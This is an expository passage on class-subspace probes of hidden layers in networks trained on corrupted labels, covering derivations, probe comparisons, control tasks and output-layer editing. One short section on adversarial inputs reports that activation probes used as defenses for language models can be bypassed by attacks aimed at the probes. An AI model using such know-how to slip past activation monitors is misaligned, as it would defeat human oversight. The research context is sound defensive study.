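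## Why the probes resist wrong labels, and how they compare with other probes

Averaging explains much of why a class-subspace probe resists wrong labels. Random errors add the same mixture of examples to every class, which makes the classes more alike but doesn't change their ranking by how well they match a new example. The derivation below is original to this reference.

### Random errors add the same term to every class

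Let M_k be the average of xxᵀ over the activation vectors x that truly belong to class k. Uncentred principal component analysis would use this matrix if all the labels were correct. Let M be the average of these matrices over all c classes, and suppose the classes are equally common. At corruption degree p, an example labelled k has probability 1 − p + p/c of belonging to class k, and probability p/c of belonging to any particular other class. The examples labelled k therefore have, on average, the matrix

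A_k = (1 − p)M_k + pM

A natural score for class k is the average squared dot product between a new vector x and the examples with that label. Apart from scaling, this is Iijima's multiple similarity with every component included. It equals

xᵀA_k x = (1 − p)xᵀM_k x + p xᵀMx

The last term is the same for every class, so the class with the highest score under clean labels keeps the highest score for any p below 1. At p = 1, only that term is left and all the classes tie.

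The same argument applies to class means. The examples labelled k have mean (1 − p)μ_k + pμ, where μ_k is the true class mean and μ is the overall mean. The pμ term adds the same amount to the dot product of x with each class mean, so the order of the dot products doesn't change. Cosines also depend on the lengths of the means, so their order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the true means have equal lengths and make equal angles with the overall mean.

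van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved the two-class version for means. Their rule compares dot products with the two class means, and it gives the same classifier when a fixed share of labels, below one half, flips at random. The proof also holds after a mapping of the examples into another set of features. If those features are the products of all pairs of entries in x, the mean of a class is M_k, so their result covers the squared score too.

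A small example has p = 0.8 and two equally common classes in the plane. Half of the redrawn labels are therefore unchanged, so 60 percent of each group still has the correct label. All the matrices are diagonal.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal entries, clean labels | 9 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Score of (2, 1.5), clean labels | 38.25 | 13.00 |
| Diagonal entries, p = 0.8 | 5.8 and 2.2 | 4.2 and 2.8 |
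| Score of (2, 1.5), p = 0.8 | 28.15 | 23.10 |

Class A is ahead both times, but the gap shrinks from 25.25 to 5.05, which is exactly a fifth of its original size. The smaller gap matters because real groups are finite. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so measuring a gap one-fifth the size equally well takes about 25 times as many examples. By this rough count, at 80 percent corruption the 6,000 training images per digit in MNIST are about as informative as 240 correctly labelled ones, and the 500 per class in CIFAR-100 are about as informative as 20.

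### Where the argument stops

MASC keeps some components, weights them equally and drops the rest, so its ranking can differ from the full score's. In the example, both groups vary most along the horizontal axis at p = 0.8. Both subspaces are the same horizontal line with one component per class, and the whole plane with two. The minimum-angle rule can't separate the classes in either case, although the weighted score still can. Below about 55 percent corruption, class B's first component is still vertical, and one component per class gives the same answers as with clean labels.

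Keeping fewer components can also work better. Suppose ten classes have collapsed to points whose vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another. At 80 percent corruption, each group has 28 percent of its uncentred variance along its own class's direction and 8 percent along each of the other nine. The first component is then exactly the right class direction, but a 99 percent threshold would keep all ten directions for every class, making the ten subspaces identical. Real layers are less extreme, but this may be why a single component beat the 99 percent threshold in several of the networks that Ketha and Ramaswamy tested. The higher threshold can still work when it keeps a direction that matters mainly to one class in that class's subspace but leaves it out of the others.

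A more serious limit is the assumption that, given an example's true class, its label carries no further information about its activation vector. This is true of raw inputs and untrained networks, because the labels were corrupted without regard to the image. It is false in a layer that has fitted the wrong labels, as probably happened in the MLP trained on MNIST at 80 percent corruption. The wrongly labelled examples in a group are then no longer typical of their true classes, so A_k no longer has the form above.

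The added term is also the same for every class only if labelling errors spread evenly across the classes. If annotators often mistake cats for dogs but never for trucks, the group labelled "dog" contains extra cats and the added term differs between classes. Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem, because examples with random labels then make up a larger share of the smaller groups.

Within these limits, the derivation fits the reported results fairly well. It predicts little harm at low corruption, and at 20 percent corruption, replacing the wrong labels with true ones improved MASC by at most 2.3 points. It predicts that the probe will work on untrained networks, and the probe on those networks beat the trained networks' own outputs at corruption degrees above 20 percent. It also predicts larger losses where each class has few examples. At 80 percent corruption, the probe fitted with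 wrong labels reached a third of the true-label probe's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, but 87 percent of it on MNIST with the MLP. This comparison is weak evidence because the networks and the difficulty of the images also differ.

The derivation explains why wrong labels do limited damage to the probe, but not why a network trained on those labels keeps information about the true classes in its hidden layers, or why the probe usually does better on a trained layer than on an untrained one.

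### Five other probes on the same layers

If averaging does much of the work, other probes that rely on averages should also resist wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy compared MASC with five alternatives on seven of their eight pairs of network and image collection, leaving out ResNet-18. They fitted every probe to the same corrupted labels and tested it on correctly labelled images, one layer at a time:

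- Nearest class mean picked the class mean with the highest cosine similarity.
- Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, trained for 20 epochs on the cross-entropy loss.
- k-nearest neighbours took a vote among the five training examples closest by cosine distance.
- Linear and quadratic discriminant analysis used the standard versions in the scikit-learn software library.

No probe was consistently the most accurate, and accuracies were broadly comparable. On the MLP trained on MNIST and AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, MASC beat both nearest class mean and logistic regression on most layers at 20 and 40 percent label corruption. On the CNNs, nearest class mean was generally best and MASC usually second, but MASC matched or beat nearest class mean at 20 to 60 percent corruption on the earliest layer tested (576 outputs) in the CNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The probes reached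 their best accuracy in different layers, so comparing them at one layer can give the wrong impression of which is better.

How many numbers a probe needs depends on what it estimates. The table gives each probe's count for a layer with 2,048 activations, ten classes and 60,000 training images.

| Probe | What it estimates | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | One mean per class | 20,480 |
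| Logistic regression | A fitted boundary | 20,490 |
| MASC with 20 components per class | One subspace per class | about 410,000 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Class means and one shared covariance matrix | about 2.1 million |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | A mean and a covariance matrix per class | about 21 million |
| k-nearest neighbours | Nothing, but it stores every training example | about 123 million |

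Nearest class mean has the fewest parameters to estimate and is least affected by sampling error, but it ignores how a class varies around its mean. It should suit the later layers of a CNN if the classes there have contracted towards their means. The earliest layer may still have useful variation in several directions, which would help MASC.

Linear discriminant analysis also uses the shared covariance matrix, to give less weight to noisy directions. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) showed that wrong labels typically stop it from reaching the best possible accuracy, however much data it has, unless the classes are equally common. The exception applies to these experiments, whose image collections have equal or nearly equal classes. With two equal classes, random errors shorten the difference between the class means without changing its direction,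 and the only spread they add to the covariance matrix lies along that difference. The method therefore chooses the same direction, and the midpoint between the means doesn't change.

Quadratic discriminant analysis has no such protection, because it inverts each class's covariance matrix separately, and inverting a mixture of matrices doesn't generally give the same mixture of their inverses. In the two-class example above, suppose both classes are Gaussian with means of zero. With clean labels, the method assigns (2, 1.5) to class A, with Q values of 4.89 for A and 5.95 for B. At p = 0.8, the values are 4.26 and 4.22, and the method assigns the point to B. The method also needs far more data. In AlexNet's largest layers, a class has far fewer training images than the layer has numbers, so the class's covariance matrix has no inverse unless the software adds a correction.

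With k-nearest neighbours, five votes are too few to average out heavy label noise. Suppose all the neighbours of a new image truly belong to its class. With ten classes and 80 percent corruption, each neighbour has a 28 percent chance of having the right label and an 8 percent chance of having any particular wrong one. If ties break at random, the vote picks the right class only about 42 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent at 20 percent corruption. Cannings and colleagues found the method robust to imperfect labels, but such results rely on the number of neighbours growing with the training set. The 42 percent figure also assumes that the neighbours' labels are random, which may not be true in a layer that has memorised the training labels.

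### Fitting a boundary to wrong labels

Logistic regression estimates only slightly more parameters than nearest class mean, so sampling error alone can't explain why it often does worse. It chooses its weights to reproduce the training labels, including the wrong ones. The other rules use labels only to assign each example to an average or group.

Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that there are two perfectly separable classes on which any linear classifier of this type, including logistic regression, does no better than guessing once some labels are flipped at random. This is a worst case, and the damage is usually smaller on ordinary data. Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that a strong penalty on large weights brings most such classifiers close to the class-mean rule, which restores their resistance to wrong labels. The damage to a logistic regression probe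 therefore depends on its settings as well as on the layer.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, compared logistic regression with MASC throughout training. In most networks, the logistic regression probe's accuracy on at least one or two layers rose and fell with the network's own accuracy. This would be expected if both were fitting the wrong labels, an explanation Ketha and Ramaswamy also suggest but call speculation.

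MASC was better than logistic regression on many layers, but not all. In the MLPs, the CNN for CIFAR-10 and AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, logistic regression did better in the early layers and MASC in the later ones. In ResNet-18 and the CNNs for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, MASC did better in the early layers and logistic regression in the later ones. A fitted boundary can give little weight to directions that all the classes share, which MASC keeps, and this could explain some of the cases where logistic regression did better.

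### Computing cost

Nearest class mean needed the least computation on every network, followed by logistic regression and then MASC. The order of the other three probes varied. On the MLPs, k-nearest neighbours needed the most computation, followed by quadratic and then linear discriminant analysis. On the CNNs, k-nearest neighbours again needed the most, and the two kinds of discriminant analysis tied. On AlexNet, quadratic discriminant analysis needed the most, followed by linear discriminant analysis and then k-nearest neighbours.

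Quadratic discriminant analysis and k-nearest neighbours switched order because of the number of multiplications each needs to classify an image. K-nearest neighbours compares the image with every training example, which takes about 123 million multiplications in a 2,048-number layer with 60,000 examples. Quadratic discriminant analysis applies one square matrix per class, which takes about 42 million for ten classes in the same layer. In a 4,096-number layer with 100 classes and 50,000 examples, k-nearest neighbours needs about 205 million and quadratic discriminant analysis about 1.7 billion. Nearest class mean needs only 20,480 multiplications in the smaller layer and 409,600 in the larger one.

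MASC multiplies by every retained basis vector, so it needs more computation as the variance threshold rises. Classifying required more operations than building the subspaces but took less time, probably because hardware handles simple projections very efficiently. With a single component per class, classification would need about as much computation as nearest class mean.

### Probe capacity and control tasks

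Accuracy isn't the only reason to prefer one probe over another, because a flexible probe may learn the task itself from information that the layer holds only in raw form. If a layer copied the pixels, a large enough classifier could still recognise the digits, but its accuracy would reveal little about the network.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity with probes on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. The probe could learn the control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

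A second task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In its control version, the target was the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last, again chosen at random for each vocabulary word. The bilinear probe in this task scores pairs of words by multiplying their activations together.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
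| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but was far better at memorising. Dropout, the usual remedy at the time, didn't make it more selective, but a much smaller hidden layer did. The case for linear probes is weaker for grammatical links, where the hidden layer added 3.3 points. Even with settings chosen for selectivity, probes with hidden layers could be more accurate than the bilinear probe, which suggests that the activations contain some grammatical information that a bilinear probe can't extract.

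The probes also made different mistakes. The one with a hidden layer was better at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often tagged singular names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect it combined two clues, ending in "s" and being a proper name, into a rule of its own.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. On an untrained version of the network, the probe scored 96.3 percent, with a selectivity of only 20.6. The second layer looks hardly better than the untrained network by accuracy alone, but the untrained network's lower selectivity suggests that its probes relied more on recognising individual words.

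Selectivity isn't a pure measure of a probe's capacity, because accuracy on control tasks depends on the layer as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean only that we can't tell whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious.

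Control tasks for words don't apply directly to the image experiments. The same words appear in the training and test text, so a memorised label still helps at test time. The test images are new, so memorisation alone can't explain MASC's accuracy on them. That accuracy might still come mostly from the probe rather than the network, so the comparison with untrained networks matters.

### Do nonlinear probes beat linear ones?

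MASC has a quadratic boundary, so it can use patterns that a linear probe misses. Recent evidence shows mostly small gains from using such patterns in modern networks. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the activations of four language models. Each probe learned from about 87,000 examples. The figures are F1 scores in percent on about 1,700 test prompts, averaged over five runs.

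| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Bilinear | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| One hidden layer | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

Of the probes here, the bilinear probe is the most similar to a class-subspace rule. For an activation vector z it computes zᵀAᵀAz, the squared length of Az. If the rows of A were orthonormal, this would be the squared length of z's projection onto a subspace. Unlike MASC, the probe learns A by reducing its errors. It scored 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than the linear probe on three models and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. With 1,700 test prompts, random variation in which prompts are chosen can shift a score by nearly a point, so only the gain on Llama stands out, and only slightly.

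The polynomial probe adds terms for products of two, three, four and five activations to the linear probe. Written in full, the quadratic term alone would need as many parameters as the square of the layer's width. Oldfield and colleagues build each term from 64 directions, which still makes each term about 64 times the size of the linear probe. To save computing time, their system can stop at the linear score when it is decisive and use the higher-order terms only for uncertain prompts.

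The nonlinear probes had a clearer advantage over the linear probe on validation prompts from the training collection than on the test set. On Llama, for example, the probe with a hidden layer led by 2.0 points on the validation prompts but by only 0.5 on the test set. Some of what the nonlinear probes learned was evidently specific to that collection. On particular categories of harmful prompt, the polynomial probe was up to 10 percent more accurate than the linear one, a larger gain than the averages show. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test small training sets, where they expect flexible probes to need stronger protection against overfitting.

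Two papers from 2026 found that nonlinear probes made little difference to their conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* probed language and vision-language models for directions and angles. Nonlinear probes were more accurate overall, but the comparison between models and the rise and fall of accuracy across layers stayed the same. *Refit the Probe* tested small networks on artificial sequence tasks. In one group of networks, a probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher than a linear one, 0.969 against 0.961 for a transformer and 0.852 against 0.804 for Mamba, another type of sequence network. In a second group, the probe with a hidden layer generally scored lower than the linear one, for example 0.525 against 0.560 in one transformer layer.

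The second paper also includes a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang, in which the labels were shuffled between whole sequences. Probes trained on the shuffled labels performed at chance in every layer, while nearly all those trained on the real labels were close to perfect. This large gap makes it unlikely that the probes' high accuracy was due to their own capacity.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat simple linear baselines at probing. These autoencoders rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Even nearest class mean is still used. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a version for language models that uses cosine similarity to compare an activation vector with the averages of the positive and negative examples.

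## A probe with one direction per class, and editing the network with it

MASC's boundaries between classes are quadratic, while those of a network's output layer are flat because the layer computes weighted sums. MASC might therefore find information in a hidden layer that the output layer cannot use. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this in their second paper with a linear probe that represents each class by a single direction. They call it the Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier (VeLPIC) and cite the classwise PCA of Das and colleagues as earlier work that also analysed each class separately.

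### How VeLPIC works

For one layer of a network, the procedure has four steps.

1. Group the activation vectors of the training examples by their training labels, including the wrong ones.
2. For each class c, compute the first uncentred principal component p_c, scaled to length 1.
3. Average the projections p_cᵀx over the class's training examples. If the average is negative, set v_c = −p_c. Otherwise set v_c = p_c.
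4. For a new activation vector x, compute v_cᵀx for every class and choose the class with the largest value.

Each score is a weighted sum of activations, so two classes a and b tie on a flat boundary through the origin, where (v_a − v_b)ᵀx = 0. Because all the class directions have length 1, the class with the largest projection is also the one whose direction makes the smallest angle with x.

Step 3 is necessary because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so software may return either p_c or −p_c. MASC doesn't need this step because it squares its dot products, but squaring can change the prediction. Suppose v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1) and x = (−3, 1). MASC with one component per class compares 9 with 1 and chooses A, although x points 162 degrees away from A's direction. VeLPIC compares −3 with 1 and chooses B.

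As with collapsed classes, the two rules can only disagree when some dot products are negative. The boundary of one-component MASC factorises as

(v_aᵀx)² − (v_bᵀx)² = [(v_a − v_b)ᵀx] [(v_a + v_b)ᵀx] = 0

The first factor gives VeLPIC's boundary and the second gives another flat surface. In a layer without negative activations, the second factor is never negative, so the rules assign the same class.

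Most layers in these experiments are of this kind. VeLPIC is the same classifier on these layers as MASC with a single component, which outperformed larger subspaces in several networks in the first paper. Comparing VeLPIC with MASC at its usual 99 percent threshold therefore largely tests how many components to keep. The information is linearly readable if VeLPIC does better. If MASC does better, the extra components may have helped in a way that another linear probe could also use.

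### How close the class direction is to the class mean

The simplest class direction is the class mean scaled to length 1. As the bound from Kim and You implies, VeLPIC's direction is close to it when the mean is long enough. A similar bound follows directly from the uncentred table A = S + μμᵀ. Let v be the first component of A, and let s be the largest variance of the group in any single direction. The value vᵀAv is at least ‖μ‖², since v maximises it and the mean's own direction already reaches that much. It is also at most s + (vᵀμ)². Putting the two together gives a bound on the angle θ between v and the mean:

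cos²θ ≥ 1 − s/‖μ‖²

This follows from a theorem in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014). If the squared length of the mean is 100 times s, the two directions are at most 6 degrees apart.

The bound depends only on the largest variance, so a class can be widely spread and still have a class direction close to its mean. Suppose a class has a mean of squared length 10 and variance 1 in each of 500 directions. The mean contributes only 2 percent of the uncentred variance, and a 99 percent threshold would keep 495 components. Yet the first component lies exactly along the mean, because the spread is equal in all directions.

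*Large Signal Libraries* (Nunes, 2026), a research note about combining trading signals, gives the exact conditions for the two directions to coincide. First, Sμ must be a multiple of μ, so that variation along the mean is uncorrelated with variation perpendicular to it. Second, the average squared projection onto the mean's direction must be larger than the average squared projection onto any perpendicular direction.

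Wrong labels can break the first condition. In the earlier example of ten classes collapsed to perpendicular points, with 80 percent corruption, the first component points exactly at the true class, but the group's mean is 41 degrees away because it includes points from the other nine classes. VeLPIC and nearest class mean by cosine would both classify every point correctly, using quite different directions.

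Real layers without negative activations usually have a large component that all classes share. Adding a shared vector of length 3, at right angles to the ten class vectors of length 1, brings the first component within about 0.1 degrees of the group's mean. In such a layer, VeLPIC is practically the same as choosing the nearest class mean by cosine.

Ketha and Ramaswamy compared MASC with nearest class mean in their first paper, but they didn't make the same comparison for VeLPIC. So we don't know whether computing a principal component has any advantage over taking an average in these networks.

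*FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2021) had already used the same first component to find wrong labels. The method squares the projection of each training example onto the component for its labelled class, divides the scores into a high and a low group, and treats the high group as correctly labelled. The network then trains on those examples, and the method repeats the selection every epoch. With 80 percent label noise on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 69.4 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for ordinary training.

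The component can also be estimated from a small share of the data. On the same data, the direction estimated from 1 percent of the examples had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction estimated from all of them, an angle of about 8 degrees. For two classes, Kim and colleagues proved a limit on how far wrong labels can tilt the component. The limit is tighter when wrong labels are rarer and when the two classes are closer to perpendicular. The proof requires correct labels to outnumber wrong ones within each group, so it doesn't cover ten classes at 80 percent corruption.

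### Probe accuracy during training

To see when the hidden accuracy arises, Ketha and Ramaswamy tracked seven of the eight network and dataset pairs from their first paper during training, omitting AlexNet on CIFAR-100. They saved each network before training, after every second epoch up to the 20th, and then after every fifth epoch (every tenth for AlexNet). At each checkpoint they fitted new probes to the corrupted labels and tested them on correctly labelled images. They published the results as curves averaged over three runs, without tables of accuracies, so the findings are mostly about which curve was higher and when.

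When 20 to 80 percent of the labels are corrupted, MASC's accuracy generally rises with the network's until the network reaches its early peak. After the peak, MASC's accuracy on its best layers usually falls much less than the network's and levels off. On some other layers, MASC is less accurate than the network.

Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the shared rise may have a common cause. But the curves start at different heights, because MASC's accuracy is well above chance before training.

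In ResNet-18, an extreme case, MASC on the first two tested layers (L0 and L1) of the untrained network was more accurate at high corruption degrees than the network's own output ever became. Training hardly changed MASC's accuracy on L0 and raised it only slightly on L1. L0 comes before the network's first main block, so its activations are still close to the image. The probe's accuracy there probably depends more on how well class subspaces work on lightly filtered photographs than on what the network learned.

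Elsewhere, training usually helped. At low corruption degrees, both probes were more accurate on the best trained layer than on the best untrained layer in every network. MASC did better with random weights on both MLPs at 80 percent corruption and on AlexNet at 60 and 80 percent. VeLPIC did so only on AlexNet at 80 percent.

This changes the interpretation of the MNIST example that opened this reference. MASC gave no evidence that training the MLP at 80 percent corruption had made the digits easier to recognise. But VeLPIC does better on the trained network than on the untrained one, so training on mostly wrong labels improved at least one layer for this simpler probe.

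In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) interpret a gap in accuracy between probe and network by dividing the network into an encoder (everything up to the last hidden layer) and a readout (the final linear layer). They fit a linear probe to the encoder's output, with a penalty on large weights. If the probe is more accurate than the network, the readout isn't making full use of the encoder.

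They mainly studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it succeeds on new examples. The encoder improved gradually throughout, while the readout adapted faster and became biased towards the training examples. The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If VeLPIC's accuracy on the last hidden layer falls after the early peak, the encoder has become less useful to the probe. If the network's accuracy is lower still, the difference is due to the readout. This division depends on the probe, because using a better linear probe would increase the share of lost accuracy assigned to the readout.

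In preliminary experiments, Ketha and Ramaswamy also tested whether dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step, changes these curves. They applied 20 percent dropout after every fully connected layer of the CNNs and before the output layer of ResNet-18. The curves for VeLPIC and MASC hardly changed, except MASC's in the later layers of the CNNs for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In those layers, MASC's accuracy usually fell at first and then rose to a peak instead of following the network's accuracy.

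### VeLPIC against MASC and logistic regression

VeLPIC was often more accurate than MASC, especially at high degrees of corruption, and on many layers it levelled off at a clearly higher accuracy. Much of the hidden accuracy can therefore be read out linearly, and MASC's extra components were often a disadvantage. For example, in the CNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, MASC worked well only in the early layers, while VeLPIC reached a comparable accuracy in the later layers too.

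MASC was more accurate than VeLPIC in the early layers of the CNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and in the later layers of both MLPs. The difference was clearest on L0 and L1 of ResNet-18, where activation vectors have 16,384 numbers. These were MASC's best layers in that network, and VeLPIC was far less accurate on them. When many labels were wrong, VeLPIC overtook MASC in the network's later layers late in training.

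Ketha and Ramaswamy noticed that MASC tends to do best on the largest layers, where VeLPIC tends to fall behind it. They suggest that a layer's size affects how much of its information a linear probe can read. In the CNN trained on CIFAR-10, however, VeLPIC beat MASC on the largest tested layer, which has 1,024 dimensions.

A layer's depth may matter as much as its size. In an early layer, the average activation for photographs of cats is probably close to the average for dogs, because both mainly reflect overall brightness and colour. The class directions would then be nearly identical, and only the further components would show how the classes differ. L0 and L1 are both large and early, so these experiments can't separate the effects of size and depth.

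A poor result for VeLPIC doesn't rule out a better linear probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried only one other, logistic regression, which was even less accurate than VeLPIC on L0 and L1 at the higher corruption degrees. They also kept MASC's threshold at 99 percent throughout, so they didn't test intermediate numbers of components, which might beat both MASC and VeLPIC.

VeLPIC and logistic regression both draw flat boundaries but choose them differently. At high corruption degrees and late in training, VeLPIC was almost always more accurate than logistic regression. It was also more accurate on most layers at low corruption degrees, though ResNet-18 at 20 percent corruption was a notable exception. These results fit Ketha and Ramaswamy's untested conjecture that logistic regression does worse because it is trained to reproduce the corrupted labels.

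Fitting a boundary by minimising a loss isn't always harmful, however. Van Rooyen and colleagues study the "unhinged" loss, which for two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1 is 1 − y wᵀx. With a penalty on large weights, the quantity to minimise is

average of (1 − y wᵀx) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives w = (1/λ) × average of yx. If the classes are equally common, this vector points from one class mean to the other, so minimising the loss produces the class-mean rule that resists random label errors.

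Under the unhinged loss, the size of each example's effect on w depends only on its activation vector. Logistic regression instead gives more weight to examples that contradict the current boundary. When the boundary is good, many of those examples have wrong labels, so further fitting can make the boundary worse. This supports a narrower form of the conjecture, that the choice of loss is the problem.

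### Writing the class directions into the output layer

A linear probe on the last hidden layer does the same kind of calculation as the network's output layer, so the probe's weights can replace the output layer's. The output layer computes its scores as z = Wh + b, where h is the activation vector of the last hidden layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the rows of W with the class directions v₁, …, v_C and set all the biases in b to zero. The score for class c is then v_cᵀh, as in VeLPIC. The softmax function doesn't change the order of the scores, so the edited network makes the same predictions as the probe. In the MLP, this replaces about 20,000 of 5.4 million parameters. The edit also changes the probabilities, but it doesn't make them reliable measures of confidence.

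MASC can't be transferred this way, because a linear layer doesn't square its dot products. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore describe VeLPIC as the step that made the edit possible. In principle, any linear probe would work, including logistic regression and nearest class mean by cosine, whose weights are the scaled class means.

They made the edit separately at each saved checkpoint and tested the result without further training. In most cases, the edit substantially improved test accuracy at every checkpoint late in training, when the unedited network had fitted many wrong labels. ResNet-18 was the main exception, and the edit lowered its test accuracy at the lower corruption degrees. Its hidden accuracy was in the early layers. No probe on the later layers did better than the network itself, and an edit to the output layer can only use the last hidden layer.

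The edited networks also stopped reproducing most of the wrong labels. In several examples, their accuracy on the corrupted training set fell to roughly the share of labels that were still correct, which is the score a network would get by giving every training image its true class. This suggests that the edited networks classified many mislabelled images correctly, but we can't tell from overall accuracy which images they got right. The pattern did not hold at 100 percent corruption.

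In the first paper, by contrast, MASC assigned nearly all training images to their corrupted labels on the later layers of most networks. Its extra components may have allowed it to reproduce those labels. If so, VeLPIC might be better than MASC at correcting a training set, but Ketha and Ramaswamy didn't test it for this purpose.

The edited network and the probe make identical predictions, so the edited network's accuracy isn't separate evidence about the hidden layer. The edit does prove that the same hidden layers can support a much more accurate network, and that the corrupted training set is enough to find suitable output weights. Ketha and Ramaswamy say they don't understand well why ordinary training misses these weights. The drop in training accuracy suggests that it misses them partly because it favors weights that fit the corrupted labels, and the original weights fit those labels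 far better than the edited ones do.

The edit discards the original output weights, so it doesn't show that the original network used the class directions. It also can't replace the comparison with random weights as a test of what training added.

Earlier work also replaced the output layer. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) examines ways to add new classes to a pretrained network by setting their output weights from the scaled mean of each class, or from several representative vectors per class. It relates the approach to neural collapse, in which trained output weights line up with the class means.

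*Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (2019) replaced the output layer of networks trained on wrong labels with a Gaussian classifier. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, so the score for a class with mean μ_c is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c. The robust version estimates the means and covariance from roughly the most compact half of the examples in each class. The figures are test accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 after the researchers changed 60 percent of the training labels.

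| Classifier | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original output layer | 40.0 | 55.4 |
| Gaussian classifier | 42.8 | 60.1 |
| Robust Gaussian classifier | 44.9 | 67.7 |
| Robust Gaussian classifiers on several layers | 54.6 | 75.5 |

The Gaussian classifiers on the last hidden layer could also be written into the output layer as weights and biases, so they had already shown that a better linear readout can exist in a network trained on wrong labels. On the ResNet, replacing only the last layer's classifier gained at most 5 points, and using several layers gained another 10. This is consistent with the VeLPIC edit failing on ResNet-18, where the useful information was also in earlier layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy leave open whether an edit could transfer information from those layers into the network's output.

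### Training after the edit

In a further experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy trained each network normally for 40 epochs, replaced its output weights with the class directions, and then trained it for another 60 epochs on the same corrupted labels. They ran each case only once, so small differences between the curves may be due to chance.

Test accuracy typically jumped right after the edit. In many cases it then declined, though usually not as far as it would have without the edit. The decline isn't surprising, since the edit makes the network fit the training labels much less well and further training pushes it to fit them again.

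The CNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept nearly all of the improvement at low and moderate corruption degrees. The CNN trained on CIFAR-10 improved only briefly, and its accuracy then followed much the same course as without the edit. The MLP trained on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent corruption ended up with lower accuracy than it would have had without the edit.

Applying VeLPIC to the hidden layers after the edit also gave mixed results. At most points in training, applying VeLPIC to a well-chosen layer of the unedited network gave the highest accuracy.

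## Class subspaces with adversarial inputs and in language models

Adversarial inputs, like wrong training labels, can make a network's answers a poor guide to what its hidden layers contain. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice. Even a network trained on correct labels can misclassify such an input, though an earlier layer may still indicate the right class.

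### Inputs altered to fool the network

Ketha, Mummani and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially-robust probes for Deep Networks*, tested this with the probes from the first study of wrong labels. They computed the probes' parameters directly from the training data, from adversarial versions of it, or from both. The probes were significantly more robust to adversarial inputs than the networks they were applied to. This would be more surprising for probes computed only from ordinary training data, since the others were fitted to the kind of change they were tested on.

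The abstract describes these alterations as directed at the networks, which limits what the result can show. Suppose that, in some layer, the network's answer depends on a direction w and the probe's on a direction v. Moving the activation vector a distance ε along w changes the probe's score by only ε times the cosine between w and v. If the two directions are nearly at right angles, the probe's answer stays the same because the attack wasn't aimed at the probe.

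Other work on image classifiers fits this explanation. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* reports that attacks on a classifier disturbed linear probes only in the later layers, so disagreement between early and late probes could be a simple way to detect attacks. But *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that probes which withstand attacks on a network's output can fail when the attack targets the probes too. A probe's robustness to attacks on the network alone is therefore little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who knows it is in use.

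### From image classes to concepts in text

Ketha and Ramaswamy say they haven't looked for latent generalization in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes an activation vector for every token. Researchers have fitted many directions and subspaces to these vectors, mostly for steering, which pushes the output towards a concept by changing the activations while the model generates text. The classes in this work are concepts such as animals, anger or group theory.

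The simplest construction is the mean-difference direction,

v_c = μ_c − μ₀

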